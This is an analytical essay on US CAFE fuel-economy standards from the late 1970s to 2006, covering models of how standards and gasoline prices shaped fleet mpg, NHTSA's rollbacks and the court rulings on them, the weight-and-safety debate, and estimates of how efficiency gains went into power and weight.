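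So the standard was clearly binding on Ford. Then drivers began to worry about whether they could find gasoline, small cars sold quickly, and by Kwoka's account the standard stopped binding, at least for a time. Until then Ford had responded through pricing and sales, so the episode doesn't refute the claim that the standards had not yet influenced design. But it shows that carmakers were taking the standards seriously before the second oil shock.

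### Greene's model of two penalties

Greene (1990), in *CAFE or Price?*, tried to measure both influences together. He assumed that a firm bears a cost for missing the standard and another for selling cars that differ from what the market wants, and that each cost grows with the square of the miss. In its simplest form, let m be the firm's average mpg, S the standard, and D the average that buyers would choose at current and recent gasoline prices. The firm minimizes

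a(m − S)² + b(m − D)²

where a and b measure how much each kind of miss hurts. At the minimum a small change in m makes no difference to the total, so

2a(m − S) + 2b(m − D) = 0

which gives

m = (aS + bD) ÷ (a + b)

The firm's average mpg is therefore a weighted average of the standard and the mpg buyers want. If buyers want 21 mpg, the standard is 24, and missing the standard hurts the firm twice as much as missing what buyers want, its fleet will average 23 mpg. Raising the standard by 1 mpg would then raise the fleet's average by two thirds of a mile per gallon, while a gasoline price increase that made buyers want 1 mpg more would raise it by one third.

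Greene's model squares the gap between a firm's fuel economy and the standard. If the flat legal fine of $50 per mile per gallon were the only penalty for missing the standard, the firm would instead minimize 50(S − m) + b(m − D)², and as long as it was below the standard it would choose m = D + 25/b. That choice doesn't depend on the standard, so raising the standard would increase fines without improving the cars. Squaring the gap fits a firm that finds each further mile per gallon of shortfall worse than the one before, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or a stricter law. It fits less well above the standard, where the model penalizes a surplus although the law rewards it with credits.

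Greene fitted the model to 15 sets of manufacturers' figures, covering domestic and imported fleets, for 1978 to 1989. He included both past and current fuel prices, because a car on sale today reflects the prices of several years ago. He found that the standards were a significant constraint on many manufacturers and "perhaps twice as important" as gasoline prices. In his later summary, he specified that they constrained every domestic manufacturer and some foreign ones. He also tested whether the standards had a different effect after 1983, when critics agree they were binding, and found no evidence that they did.

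DeCicco reads the same coefficients as giving the standards about 75 percent of the credit, rather than the two thirds that "twice as important" would suggest. He adds that the price effect was only marginally significant and that Greene could not rule out an effect of zero. The data don't give a precise estimate of the price effect, so this doesn't show that prices did nothing.

The data also cover only twelve combinations of standard and gasoline price, several of them alike, because in any one year every carmaker faced the same car standard and much the same gasoline prices. Fifteen fleets over twelve years could still give up to 180 observations, and the extra observations help because they show how different firms responded to the same conditions. The test for a change after 1983 has only about six years of data on each side, so it could easily miss a real difference.

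### Trucks, cheap gasoline and unconstrained firms

The statistics can't settle whether standards or fuel prices caused the improvement, so it helps to look at cases in which one influence was present and the other was weak or missing. Light trucks are a good first case because they used the same gasoline as cars but had looser standards.

| | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of domestic models, 1975 | 4,380 lb | 4,227 lb |
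| Average weight of domestic models, 1983 | 3,310 lb | 3,977 lb |
| Change in weight | −24% | −6% |
| Average mpg, 1973 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Highest average mpg | 28.6 (1988) | 21.6 (1987) |
| Change in mpg | +101% | +73% |

Greene's figures on vehicle weight suggest that the standards mattered more than fuel prices. If expensive gasoline had been enough to take 1,070 pounds out of the average domestic car, it should have taken more than 250 out of the average truck. The changes after fuel became cheap are stronger evidence. Between 1983 and 1996, domestic trucks, which had a weaker standard, gained 380 pounds, more than they had lost, while cars gained only 110.

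But the difference is less dramatic in DeCicco's mpg figures. Trucks' mpg improved by 73 percent with hardly any loss of weight, a large gain for vehicles with an easy standard. Fuel prices may have caused much of this gain. Carmakers may also have developed better engines and gearboxes to meet the car standard and then used them in trucks, in which case comparing trucks with cars understates the effect of the standards.

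Trucks and cars also differed in other ways. Many truck buyers needed to carry or tow heavy loads, so they had less interest in a lighter vehicle at any fuel price. The later weight gain partly reflects the arrival of the minivan and the modern sport-utility vehicle in the 1980s. The gas-guzzler tax also applied only to cars. It began in 1980 at $200 to $550 on cars that got less than 15 mpg, and by 1986 it covered every car below 22.5 mpg.

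Goldberg considers the tax minor, because only 18 models were subject to it in 1987 and most of the 49 in 1989 were expensive European cars. This may underrate the tax, because those counts leave out any models that carmakers improved or dropped to avoid it. J. D. Khazzoom found a statistical link between the size of the tax and new-car mpg from 1978 to 1990. The tax may therefore have caused some of the improvement in cars that appears to come from the CAFE standards.

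After 1981, gasoline got cheaper while the car standard rose from 22 to 27.5 mpg. In 1986 the price of crude oil roughly halved, and by the end of the decade, adjusted for inflation, gasoline cost about what it had in 1972, according to Ross (1989), in *Energy and Transportation*. If fuel prices had determined fuel economy, mpg should have fallen back toward its level in the early 1970s, but it stayed near twice that level.

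In 1985, after four years of cheaper fuel, the firms best known for big cars were slightly below the standard of 27.5 mpg, as expected from Greene's weighted average. Officially, General Motors averaged 25.1 mpg, Ford 25.9 and Chrysler 27.1. Japanese firms were consistently above the standard.

High mpg in 1988 doesn't prove that the standards were holding it up, because earlier high fuel prices could also have had lasting effects. Designs take years, so the 1985 models came from decisions made when gasoline was near its peak price. Engineers also still knew how to build efficient transmissions after oil got cheaper. Joyce Dargay and Dermot Gately found that US demand for oil in transportation fell by about 0.21 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, but rose by only 0.04 percent for each 1 percent fall. If mpg behaves similarly, a price shock can keep it higher even after prices fall.

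New cars improved from 27.0 mpg to 28.6 in the late 1980s, even though NHTSA lowered the standard to 26 mpg for 1986 through 1988 and gasoline was cheap. Neither the standard nor the gasoline price at the time explains that improvement. It probably came from work already under way and from the growing number of efficient engines and gearboxes in production.

Greene also looked at firms that the standards didn't constrain, meaning those whose average was already at least 1 mpg above the standard due three years later. In his model, a is zero for these firms, so they build what buyers want. A 10 percent rise in gasoline prices raised their mpg by only about 2 percent in the long run. If General Motors and Ford would have reacted as weakly without a standard, the law caused most of their gain.

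That assumption is doubtful. A company that already sold mostly small cars had little weight left to remove. When gasoline became expensive, it could sell more of the same cars, and its average would hardly change. General Motors had many 4,000-pound sedans that customers were abandoning, so it had much more to change and a stronger commercial reason to do it. Greene's definition also sorts firms by their results, so a carmaker that responded strongly enough to gasoline prices would have exceeded the standard and counted as unconstrained.

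On balance, the evidence favors the standards over fuel prices as the cause of improvement after 1981, when the standards were rising and gasoline prices were not. The steep drop in car weight before 1979 could be due as much to the oil embargo as to the law. It seems reasonable to credit the standards with more than half of the improvement over the whole period, but the more precise published estimates of two-thirds or three-quarters come from twelve years of data in which the effects of standards and fuel prices were often hard to separate.

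### What carmakers could do without new designs

A carmaker that learns in March that it will miss the standard can't design a new engine by September, but it can change its prices. Kwoka found that in 1976 and 1977 a big car cost about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much as a small one at the three largest American firms. Most carmakers seem to have widened that gap when the first standard took effect with the 1978 models. The gap soon narrowed again because a rise in the yen made imported small cars more expensive.

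Goldberg built a model to estimate how much this kind of response could achieve. She used a federal survey of about 7,000 households a year, from 1984 to 1990, to estimate how buyers choose among new and used cars of different classes and how far they drive. She combined this with a model in which carmakers set prices to maximize profit and paid the CAFE fine if they fell short of the standard. Carmakers could also change how much of their production counted as domestic by changing the share of American and Canadian parts, but the model otherwise kept the cars the same. She then removed the standard from the model for 1989 and calculated new prices and sales.

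Without the standard, American firms would have charged 0.5 percent more for small cars and 1.6 percent less for full-size ones. Full-size cars would have gained 6 percent in market share, and the domestic fleets would have averaged 1.2 mpg less.

Much of that 1.2 mpg comes from how cars are classified as domestic or imported. The standard gave American firms a reason to keep building small cars at home, because those cars offset big ones in the domestic average. In the simulation without the standard, the firms move all subcompact and compact production abroad, so the small cars drop out of the domestic figure but stay on American roads. The firms move because, by Goldberg's estimates, a subcompact is $20 cheaper to produce abroad and a compact $140 cheaper. No company would relocate its factories for $20 a car, so this part of the result is fragile.

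Goldberg estimated that the standard saved 19 million gallons of fuel a year by changing vehicle prices and the sales mix. She called the effect substantial, but it comes to only about two gallons for each of the 10.4 million new cars and light trucks in her model. She also estimated that gasoline taxes would have had to rise by 780 percent to save the same amount. She warned, however, that drivers might react differently to a fuel-price shock on the scale of the 1970s, which her data did not include.

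DeCicco, by contrast, credited the standards with saving 2.5 million barrels a day by 1991. He estimated how much more fuel cars and light trucks would have used at 1977 mpg, and attributed three quarters of the difference to the standards. Goldberg's 19 million gallons a year is about 1,240 barrels a day. Even if fifteen model years had each saved that much, the total would be less than 1 percent of DeCicco's figure.

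His figure depends on Greene's coefficients and could be well off, but not by a factor of a hundred. Any fuel the standards saved came almost entirely from getting carmakers to build different cars, and carmakers had to know the standards years in advance to do that.

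## 1985 to 2001: the standards are relaxed and then frozen

The car standard reached 27.5 mpg in model year 1985, as Congress had required in 1975. On September 30, 1985, NHTSA lowered the standard to 26.0 mpg for 1986, and it kept that number for 1987 and 1988. It chose 26.5 for 1989 and let the standard return to 27.5 for 1990, according to NHTSA's *Passenger Automobile Average Fuel Economy Standards, Model Year 1989* (1989). The 1975 Act allowed these reductions by letting the Department of Transportation replace 27.5 with whatever it judged to be the "maximum feasible" average.

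### Light trucks came first

NHTSA had already made a proportionally larger cut for light trucks. In 1980 it set truck standards of 20.0 mpg for 1984 and 21.0 mpg for 1985. It assumed that gasoline would stay expensive and that buyers would want small pickups, and it based the standards on what Ford, the "least capable" of the large manufacturers, could achieve. In November 1983 Ford asked NHTSA to lower both standards by 1 mpg, and two months later it asked for 19.5 mpg in 1985. NHTSA left the 1984 standard alone because that model year had begun. In October 1984 it lowered the 1985 standard to 19.5 mpg, as Ford had asked.

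Consumer groups sued, but the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the cut in *Center for Auto Safety v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1986). The court set out the agency's explanation of why the fuel economy of Ford's trucks was 1.5 mpg below the 1980 forecast. Bigger engines had lowered it by 0.9 mpg, extra weight by 0.5, tuning engines for performance by 0.2, lower demand for diesels by 0.1, and smaller items such as more four-wheel drive by 0.2. Fuel injection had raised it by 0.4.

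Most of that list reflects what customers wanted, but some of it reflects Ford's own decisions. Ford chose the tuning, and it dropped two small engines because too few people were buying them. NHTSA had expected those engines to be in over 80 percent of Ford's standard pickups. Ford's lawyer conceded in court that General Motors was ahead because it had more money to develop advanced technology.

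| Light trucks, mpg | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's projection for Ford | 19.5 | 20.4 |
| NHTSA's projection for General Motors | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| NHTSA's projection for Chrysler | 20.3 | 21.5 |
| Standard adopted | 19.5 | 20.0 |

For 1986, NHTSA set the standard below the fuel economy it projected for each of the three firms. It pointed out that Ford might reach only 19.6 mpg if buyers kept choosing large trucks, that General Motors' planned engine improvements might fail, and that neither firm would have time to recover. This was generous, because firms that beat the standard could save the surplus as credits for up to three years.

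In 1975 the legislators who negotiated the final Act had written that the standard should not depend on the manufacturer that would find it hardest to meet. NHTSA replied that it had to choose a level that every firm with a substantial share of the market, which included Ford, could reach.

### The cut from 27.5 to 26

General Motors and Ford then asked for relief on cars as well. General Motors' 1985 cars fell 2.4 mpg short of the standard, and Ford's fell 1.6 mpg short. Time reported that fines could reach $400 million for General Motors and $80 million for Ford. At the statutory rate, General Motors' fine would have been $120 a car.

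The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1988), which sets out NHTSA's reasons. The agency found that both companies had made adequate plans in the early 1980s to reach 27.5 mpg. Gasoline prices began a long decline in 1983, and buyers moved to larger and faster cars. By the autumn of 1985 it was too late to redesign anything for 1986, so the companies could comply only by pushing small cars or limiting sales of big ones. NHTSA predicted that this would eliminate hundreds of thousands of sales and tens of thousands of jobs. It weighed those losses against a fuel saving of at most 210 million gallons a year, or 0.3 percent of the country's gasoline use. Even that saving was uncertain, because a customer who couldn't get a new large car might keep an old one that used more fuel.

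The fuel estimate seems reasonable for a single model year. A car that gets 26 mpg instead of 27.5 burns about 210 extra gallons over 100,000 miles, and NHTSA's total of 1.54 billion gallons over the life of the 1986 fleet is about the extra fuel that seven million such cars would burn. NHTSA put the effect at 0.09 percent of annual petroleum use, but any single model year will look small beside national consumption. Fifteen consecutive model years with the same effect would add up to about 1.4 percent.

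The job estimate is harder to accept. A firm averaging 26.0 mpg against a standard of 27.5 would have owed $75 a car, which is too little to drive away hundreds of thousands of customers. NHTSA's figures make sense only if General Motors and Ford would have withheld popular cars rather than pay. The agency had long refused to treat the fine as a price firms could choose to pay, and the appeals court had accepted that position in an earlier case. The position is a defensible reading of a law that made missing the standard unlawful, but it made the standard look much more expensive than it would have been for a company willing to pay the fine.

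The Act let the Secretary of Transportation lower the standard to 26.0 mpg if conditions warranted it, as the Heritage Foundation noted in arguing for relaxation. Any lower standard would have had to go to Congress. NHTSA concluded that 26.0 mpg was also the most that General Motors and Ford could achieve.

The following January NHTSA (1986) proposed a range of 26.0 to 27.5 mpg for 1987 and 1988, and again chose the lowest figure. The Federal Trade Commission staff's *Comments of the Bureaus of Competition, Economics and Consumer Protection* (1986) also opposed keeping the standard at 27.5.

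### Chrysler's objection

Chrysler wanted the standard kept at 27.5 mpg. It said it had spent $4.8 billion converting most of its cars to front-wheel drive to meet that standard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Relaxes Standards on Fuel Mileage* (1985). "We proved the technology exists to obey the law," the company's spokesman said. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *History of Fuel Economy* (2011) quotes Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, as saying that the country was about to put up a tombstone for its energy policy. Chrysler later filed a brief asking the appeals court to send the decision back to NHTSA.

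The complaint was as much about fairness between competitors as about energy. Chrysler had paid for new factories and designs, while its rivals could keep selling large cars without a fine. Chrysler also stood to gain from strict enforcement. In September, Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that General Motors and Ford might have to temporarily stop selling some of their popular big cars, which could have increased demand for small ones.

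Chrysler probably did not spend the whole $4.8 billion because of the law. Around 1980, when gasoline was expensive, its executive Hal Sperlich told the trade magazine Automotive Fleet that if the company could put its planned 1985 cars on sale at once, "we'd be sold out". He had once worried that the standards would force small cars on unwilling buyers, but by then buyers wanted better mileage than the standards required. Chrysler's official 1985 average was 27.1 miles per gallon, slightly below the 27.5 target, although press reports that year described the company as complying. Still, Chrysler had built much the same kinds of cars as General Motors and Ford, so its getting that close suggests the technology was available. It is weaker evidence of what reaching the target would have cost those two larger companies, which had more big-car customers.

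### What the judges allowed

The consumer groups, joined by California and several cities, argued that Congress had wanted the standards to push demand toward efficient cars, and that NHTSA was instead letting demand determine the standards. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice. She relied on the 1986 truck decision, which had held that Congress distrusted the market but had not made consumer demand irrelevant. NHTSA could not follow demand so far that it ignored conservation, and it could not impose harsh economic damage on the industry. Congress had not said how to weigh the four factors within those limits, so the judges asked only whether the agency's balance was reasonable.

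The 1986 judges called it "disheartening" to watch conservation measures erode. Ginsburg wrote that lowering the standard whenever large manufacturers said they couldn't meet it would "completely vitiate the statutory scheme". She accepted the cut because NHTSA had found that the companies had made a real effort to meet the standard.

Ginsburg also considered a separate claim that NHTSA should have prepared a full environmental study. On that claim, she gave weight to the agency's assurance that 1986 was a special case, decided under time pressure. By the time she wrote this, the agency had applied the same 26.0 mpg standard to two more model years.

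NHTSA was lenient in other cases, but it refused to reopen the 1984 and 1985 car standards after the fact. The same court upheld that refusal in *General Motors Corp. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Admin* (1990), reported in the Environmental Law Reporter.

### When a firm's own plans decide what is feasible

Suppose a carmaker averages 26 mpg and could develop an engine that would raise its average to 27.5 in four years. If it develops the engine, the agency finds 27.5 feasible and keeps the standard. If it doesn't, by the deadline it has no time left to do so, and the maximum feasible average is 26. The agency then lowers the standard, and the carmaker owes no fine. A carmaker that expects this has little reason to develop the engine unless customers will pay for it, and they may not when gasoline is cheap.

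The notice rules made the problem worse. The 18-month minimum applied only to stricter standards, so NHTSA could announce a weaker one at the last moment. It issued the 1986 and 1989 car standards on September 30, about when the new models went on sale. By then automakers had made all the engineering decisions years earlier and could still change only their sales mix.

NHTSA knew about this danger and wrote in 1985 that a cut would be inappropriate if firms could not comply only because they had earlier declined to take appropriate steps. It later called this the "reasonable efforts" test. The test was hard to apply because evidence about effort came largely from the companies' own product plans, and officials had to judge which engines a firm could have developed but didn't.

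NHTSA interpreted feasibility very loosely in its decision on the 1989 standard. General Motors had averaged 27.6 mpg in 1988, when the law required only 26.0, and it forecast 27.2 for 1989. NHTSA nonetheless rated the company's maximum capability at 26.5. The agency argued that General Motors' average was high partly because the company had lost sales of large cars, and with them, by the company's own estimate, 75,000 jobs in three years, and that winning those customers back would require bigger engines and roomier cars, which would lower its mpg. Ford, which had stayed competitive across the whole market, was averaging about 26.5.

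The Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen, two consumer groups, blamed General Motors' losses on poor quality and styling. They also noted that the company had underestimated its own average by 0.4 mpg in 1987 and 0.7 in 1988. They wanted it to use more engines with four valves per cylinder, which could improve both performance and fuel economy. General Motors already had one, the Quad 4, in three models. NHTSA answered that there was no time to put it in other models for 1989, and that a careful manufacturer tries out a new engine in small numbers first. Both points are reasonable, but the first would apply to almost any technology at the start of a model year.

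NHTSA was right that a company's average can rise because it is losing customers, so General Motors' average of 27.6 mpg doesn't prove that it could have met a 27.5 mpg standard in 1986 without damage. But it is hard to see how 26.5 could be the *maximum* feasible average for a company that was forecasting 27.2. By 1989 the agency was in effect asking what a firm would sell if the standard were lower.

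The record does not show that General Motors and Ford held back on cars to get relief. By 1985 they had spent billions and come within 2.4 and 1.6 mpg of the target, respectively, which they probably would not have done if they had expected a cut from the start. The evidence of holding back is stronger for trucks, because Ford tuned its truck engines for power and then received the standard it asked for. The court also said that if the standard followed Ford, General Motors and Chrysler would have less reason to add technology that would raise their prices.

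NHTSA also relaxed the standard because it thought a strict one would encourage carmakers to replace American parts with foreign ones, which would eliminate American jobs without saving gasoline. The law counted domestic and imported cars separately, so Ford could raise its domestic average by 0.6 mpg by buying enough foreign parts for two large sedans to move them into its import fleet. NHTSA thought a strict standard also favored Japanese firms, which had started with small cars and could add large ones freely.

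The standard went back to 27.5 for 1990 largely because oil imports were rising again, the agency said.

### Senator Bryan's bill and the spending riders

Supporters of higher standards then tried to get Congress to set the standard itself, as it had in 1975. Senators Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, and Slade Gorton, a Washington State Republican, led the effort in 1990, and Bryan made another proposal in 1991. Such bills won majorities in several Congresses but failed because of filibusters and veto threats (DeCicco, 1995, *Projected Fuel Savings and Emissions Reductions from Light-Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards*). In a filibuster, senators block a bill by refusing to end debate, and stopping them takes 60 of 100 votes.

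Estimates of what Bryan's 1991 bill would save ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 million barrels of oil a day. A major reason for the range was that analysts disagreed about how much fuel economy would improve without a new law. The Department of Energy expected market forces to raise it by about 1.6 percent a year, so a new standard would add less. DeCicco assumed no improvement, and pointed out that data through 1993 had contradicted the department's earlier forecasts. He also modeled what the bill would achieve if a later administration weakened it, as had happened to the existing standards in the 1980s. In that case, cars and trucks together would average 32.5 mpg after ten years, compared with 25.0 in 1993.

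Bill Clinton supported higher standards during his campaign, but his administration left them out of its October 1993 climate plan. In April 1994 NHTSA started work on truck standards for model years 1998 to 2006. Congress stopped that work by attaching a series of limits, known as riders, to the agency's funding from 1996. The riders barred NHTSA from even considering a change (NHTSA, 2003). The car standard stayed at 27.5 mpg and the truck standard at 20.7 mpg.

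A rider lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it, so Congress had to renew the ban each year. But the ban was hard to defeat, because a president who objected would have had to veto the whole transportation budget. Opponents of higher standards, who had needed a filibuster or a veto threat to keep the law as it was in the early 1990s, now had the ban in a bill that had to pass.

The riders also suspended the maximum-feasible test, so the agency could not take a new technology into account, however cheap it became. DeCicco and Gordon (1993), in *Steering with Prices*, had already found that new-vehicle mpg was staying just above the level the standards required and that nothing in the market was likely to raise it. Engineers kept improving engines during the freeze, but carmakers used the gains mostly to add power and weight.

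In July 2001 Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta asked Congress to lift the ban, and the spending law passed that December omitted it. Congress had also asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the standards, and the council's most disputed finding was about traffic deaths.

### Weight, size and deaths

Opponents had argued for years that the standards made cars less safe. In 1986 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, and Consumer Alert began arguing in court that NHTSA was ignoring deaths in smaller cars (Kazman 2011, *CEI's CAFE Litigation*). They lost on the merits in 1990. In 1992 the appeals court ordered NHTSA to better explain its decision on the 1990 standard. The agency did so and kept the standard at 27.5 mpg, and the court accepted its explanation in 1995. NHTSA itself had worried that a strict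 standard might discourage carmakers from adding airbags, because they add weight.

In 1989, Crandall and Graham published the best-known estimate of how many deaths the standards would cause by making cars lighter. They estimated that 1989 cars were about 500 pounds, or 14 percent, lighter than they would have been if carmakers had responded only to market forces such as fuel prices, and they attributed the difference to the standards. They then applied estimates of how the risk of death rises as cars get lighter, and calculated that there would be 2,200 to 3,900 additional deaths over ten years of driving in cars of that model year.

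The first step is weaker because it conflicts with Crandall's earlier claim that fuel prices, not the standards, had changed cars up to 1983. Greene found the same conflict in a 1995 book by Pietro Nivola and Crandall. In their regressions, the standards accounted for most of the weight loss since 1968, but fuel prices accounted for essentially all of the gain in mpg.

The second step depends on what makes a light car dangerous. If two cars with masses m₁ and m₂ collide head-on and stick together, the first car's change in speed is

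Δv₁ = closing speed × m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

When a 3,000-pound car hits a 4,000-pound car at a closing speed of 70 mph, the lighter car's speed changes by 40 mph and the heavier car's by 30 mph. If the lighter car weighed 750 pounds less, its speed would change by about 45 mph. But if both cars weighed a quarter less, the changes would still be 40 and 30 mph, because they depend on the ratio of the two cars' weights.

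Size also protects people, because a longer front end gives the car more distance to stop in a crash. Slowing evenly from 35 mph takes about 20 times the force of gravity over two feet, and about 14 times over three feet. So a car made lighter with better materials need not lose this protection if it keeps its length. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, cars mostly became lighter and smaller at once, which makes the effects of weight and size very hard to separate in the accident data.

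The National Research Council's committee reported in 2002 that the lighter and smaller vehicles of that period had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths in 1993. It attributed only part of the weight loss to the standards, so the figure was not an estimate of deaths caused by the law, though people have often cited it as one. Two members, Greene and the auto-industry analyst Maryann Keller, dissented. They thought the evidence too uncertain to support any such number, because a change in the weight of the whole fleet affects both vehicles in a collision and because the accident data did not properly separate weight from size and from who was driving. Greene was hardly neutral, having defended the standards for years, but the objection about size was sound.

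Charles Kahane of NHTSA tried to answer this in 2012 by estimating how the rate of fatal crashes changes when a vehicle loses 100 pounds and keeps the same footprint. The rate rose by about 1.6 percent for lighter cars and about 0.5 percent for heavier cars, and fell slightly for the heaviest pickups and sport-utility vehicles. The last two estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The pattern fits the collision arithmetic, since taking weight out of the heaviest vehicles protects the people they hit.

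Crandall and Graham were therefore probably right that some people died because cars shrank, but their estimate of how many deaths the standards caused depends on a doubtful judgment about how much of the shrinkage was due to the standards and how much to fuel prices. The danger also came partly from the form of the rule, which set the same target for cars of every size and so rewarded firms for selling smaller ones. When NHTSA rewrote the truck standards in 2006, it tied each target to the vehicle's size. Its *Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks Model Years 2008-2011* lists "enhancing safety" among the aims.

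## 1985 to 2006: efficiency technology goes into power and weight

The car standard stayed at or close to 27.5 mpg for two decades after 1985. Engineers kept improving cars, but drivers saved little fuel as a result. The average for cars in use rose from 13.4 mpg in 1973 to 21.2 in 1991, but only to 22.4 by 2006, according to the University of Michigan's *Fuel efficiency of vehicles on the road*.

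Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimates that the fuel economy of new cars and light trucks could have risen by nearly 60 percent from 1980 to 2006 if their weight and engine power had stayed at 1980 levels. It actually rose by 15 percent. Carmakers used most of the remaining potential gain to make vehicles heavier and engines much more powerful.

### Estimating the frontier

Knittel measured progress by looking at changes in the combinations of mpg, weight and power that a carmaker could offer at the same cost. Better technology improves the whole set of combinations, so a car of the same weight and power gets more mpg. It would be ideal to track how fast the cost of building a car of a given weight, power and mpg falls, but carmakers don't publish those costs, and list prices include profit margins that changed with competition.

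He collected data on nearly every model sold from 1980 to 2006, including about 14,400 entries for cars, and fitted this equation:

ln(mpg) = Tₜ + b₁ ln(weight) + b₂ ln(horsepower) + b₃ ln(torque) + controls + error

Torque is the engine's twisting force, which matters most for towing. The version used here controls for the type of gearbox, whether the engine is a diesel, and who made the car. Because the equation uses logarithms, each b is roughly the percentage change in mpg that goes with a 1 percent change in weight, horsepower or torque. The b's come from comparing different models in the same year.

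Tₜ is the year effect, a separate number for each model year, set to zero in 1980. It measures how much more mpg a car gets than a 1980 car with the same weight, horsepower, torque and control variables. A rough comparison, which needs no statistics, holds only weight or only horsepower constant. A 3,000-pound car got about 10 mpg more in 2006 than in 1980, and a 150-horsepower car got about 12 mpg more. The equation holds both constant at once.

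The year effects only approximate the technical frontier, because they describe the average model on sale rather than the best one engineers could have built. They rise when someone invents a better engine, but also when carmakers start fitting a part that has existed for years. Much of the progress came from wider use of existing parts, as fuel injection and lock-up converters spread to nearly every car and engines with more than two valves per cylinder became common.

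For cars, a 10 percent reduction in weight is associated with 4.2 percent higher mpg, and a 10 percent reduction in horsepower with 2.6 percent higher mpg. Torque makes little difference. For light trucks, a 10 percent reduction in weight is associated with 3.6 percent higher mpg, and torque matters more than horsepower, probably because carmakers tune truck engines for towing.

The year effect for cars in 2006 is 0.511 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^0.511 is 1.67, a 2006 car got 67 percent more mpg than a comparable 1980 car. Knittel's six versions of the equation give between 62 and 69 percent for cars, so his summary of "nearly 60 percent" is slightly low. His 2009 working paper of the same title said nearly 50 percent, which is about what one gets by reading the logarithm as a percentage. When he let the trade-offs change over time, the 2006 effect ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, or 53 to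 86 percent. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, but every version puts it far above what buyers got in mpg.

The actual gain also depends on whether light trucks are counted. Cars sold in 2004 got about 20 percent more mpg than those sold in 1980. Cars and light trucks together gained less than 6.5 percent over the same years, because trucks grew from about a fifth of sales to just over half.

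### Where the average car's gain went

The average car on offer in 1980 got 22.9 mpg, weighed 3,042 pounds and had 111 horsepower. In 2006 it got 27.1 mpg, weighed 3,455 pounds and had 247 horsepower. The breakdown of this change below is calculated from Knittel's published averages and coefficients, but he did not report it himself. It uses log points. One log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, which for small changes is about 1 percent.

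| Step | Change in log points | Mpg after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Average car on offer, 1980 | | 22.9 |
| Frontier gain | +51.1 | 38.2 |
| 14 percent more weight | −5.3 | 36.2 |
| 123 percent more horsepower | −21.0 | 29.3 |
| 46 percent more torque | −1.7 | 28.8 |
| Controls and remainder | −6.1 | 27.1 |

With 2006 technology, the average 1980 car would have got about 38 mpg. Carmakers kept about a third of this potential gain as higher mpg and used more than half of it to offset extra weight and power. Although a 1 percent increase in weight lowers mpg more than a 1 percent increase in horsepower, offsetting the added horsepower used four times as much of the gain as offsetting the added weight, because horsepower more than doubled while weight rose by only 14 percent.

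More than half of the last step comes from transmissions. The year effects describe cars with automatic transmissions. Manual cars, which were 35 percent of the entries in both years, started with an advantage of about 10 percent and lost nearly all of it as automatics improved, so they gained less than the 51 log points. A drop in the number of diesels accounts for another 1.4 points. The rest comes from changes in which firms offered the most models and from rounding in a calculation based on averages.

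The split counts every model on offer equally, so a Lamborghini Countach matters as much as a Honda Accord. Among the cars people bought, horsepower rose somewhat less, by 80 percent from 1980 to 2004, which at the same coefficient lowered fuel economy by about 15 log points. Knittel's results hardly changed when he weighted his equation by sales.

### Progress or just more expensive cars

The method assumes that carmakers spent about the same on fuel-saving hardware every year. If they spent $1,000 more on it for a 2006 car than for a 1980 one, part of the apparent progress came from higher spending. Knittel had no data on this spending, so he used proxies. Controlling for each car's price relative to others that year lowered the 2006 effect from 0.511 to 0.483, and controlling for its inflation-adjusted price lowered it to 0.500. Comparing luxury brands with ordinary ones from the same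 firm, such as Lexus with Toyota, gave 0.460.

These changes are small, but price is a poor proxy for spending on fuel-saving parts. In Knittel's results, a car that cost twice as much as another of the same weight and power got about 3 percent fewer miles per gallon. If price tracked that spending, the more expensive car should have done better. Price probably reflects leather seats and brand more than valves and gearboxes, so the tests can't rule out that spending on fuel-saving parts grew.

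This matters more for measuring how much engineers invented than for describing how the technology was used. Whatever the hardware cost, carmakers put it into the cars, buyers paid for it, and most of the benefit went to something other than mpg.

### Fast at first, then slower

The frontier gain was far from steady. The table gives the average yearly gain for cars, calculated from the same year effects.

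| Model years | Yearly gain in log points | Car standard | Gasoline price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1985 | 3.7 | Rises from 20 to 27.5 mpg | Peaks in 1981, then falls |
| 1985–1990 | 1.7 | Falls to 26, returns to 27.5 | Mostly low |
| 1990–1995 | 2.0 | 27.5 | Low |
| 1995–2000 | 1.0 | 27.5 | Low |
| 2000–2006 | 1.5 | 27.5 | Rising by the end |

After 1985 the yearly gain averaged about 1.6 log points, less than half the earlier pace. Gains were fastest when standards were rising and gasoline was expensive, so either could be the cause. Comparing years within that period doesn't separate the two either. From 1981 to 1985, the yearly gain fell from 5.5 log points to 2.6, but the yearly increase in the standard also fell, from 2 mpg to 0.5 mpg, and gasoline got cheaper.

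Knittel ran a simple regression of the yearly gain on gasoline prices and the fuel-economy standard. For cars, doubling the price of gasoline was associated with about 2 log points of extra progress a year, and a 10 percent increase in the standard with about 1 point. The gasoline estimate was statistically firmer, while the estimate for the standard was only marginally significant. There are only 26 yearly observations, and the car standard didn't change in most of them, so the result rests largely on the early 1980s. Knittel warns against drawing strong conclusions from it.

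For light trucks, yearly progress was more closely correlated with changes in the car standard than with changes in the truck standard. That fits the idea that technology developed for cars was later used in trucks, but the correlation is weak, and it is not statistically significant once the regression includes gasoline prices.

A third possible reason for the slowdown is that carmakers had already made the easiest changes, such as switching from rear-wheel to front-wheel drive, which a firm can do only once. In *Fuel economy improvements in US climate commitment on par with 1970s gains* (2015), a University of Washington news release, the engineer Don MacKenzie cautioned that the changes of the 1970s "look like low-hanging fruit, but that doesn't mean they were easy."

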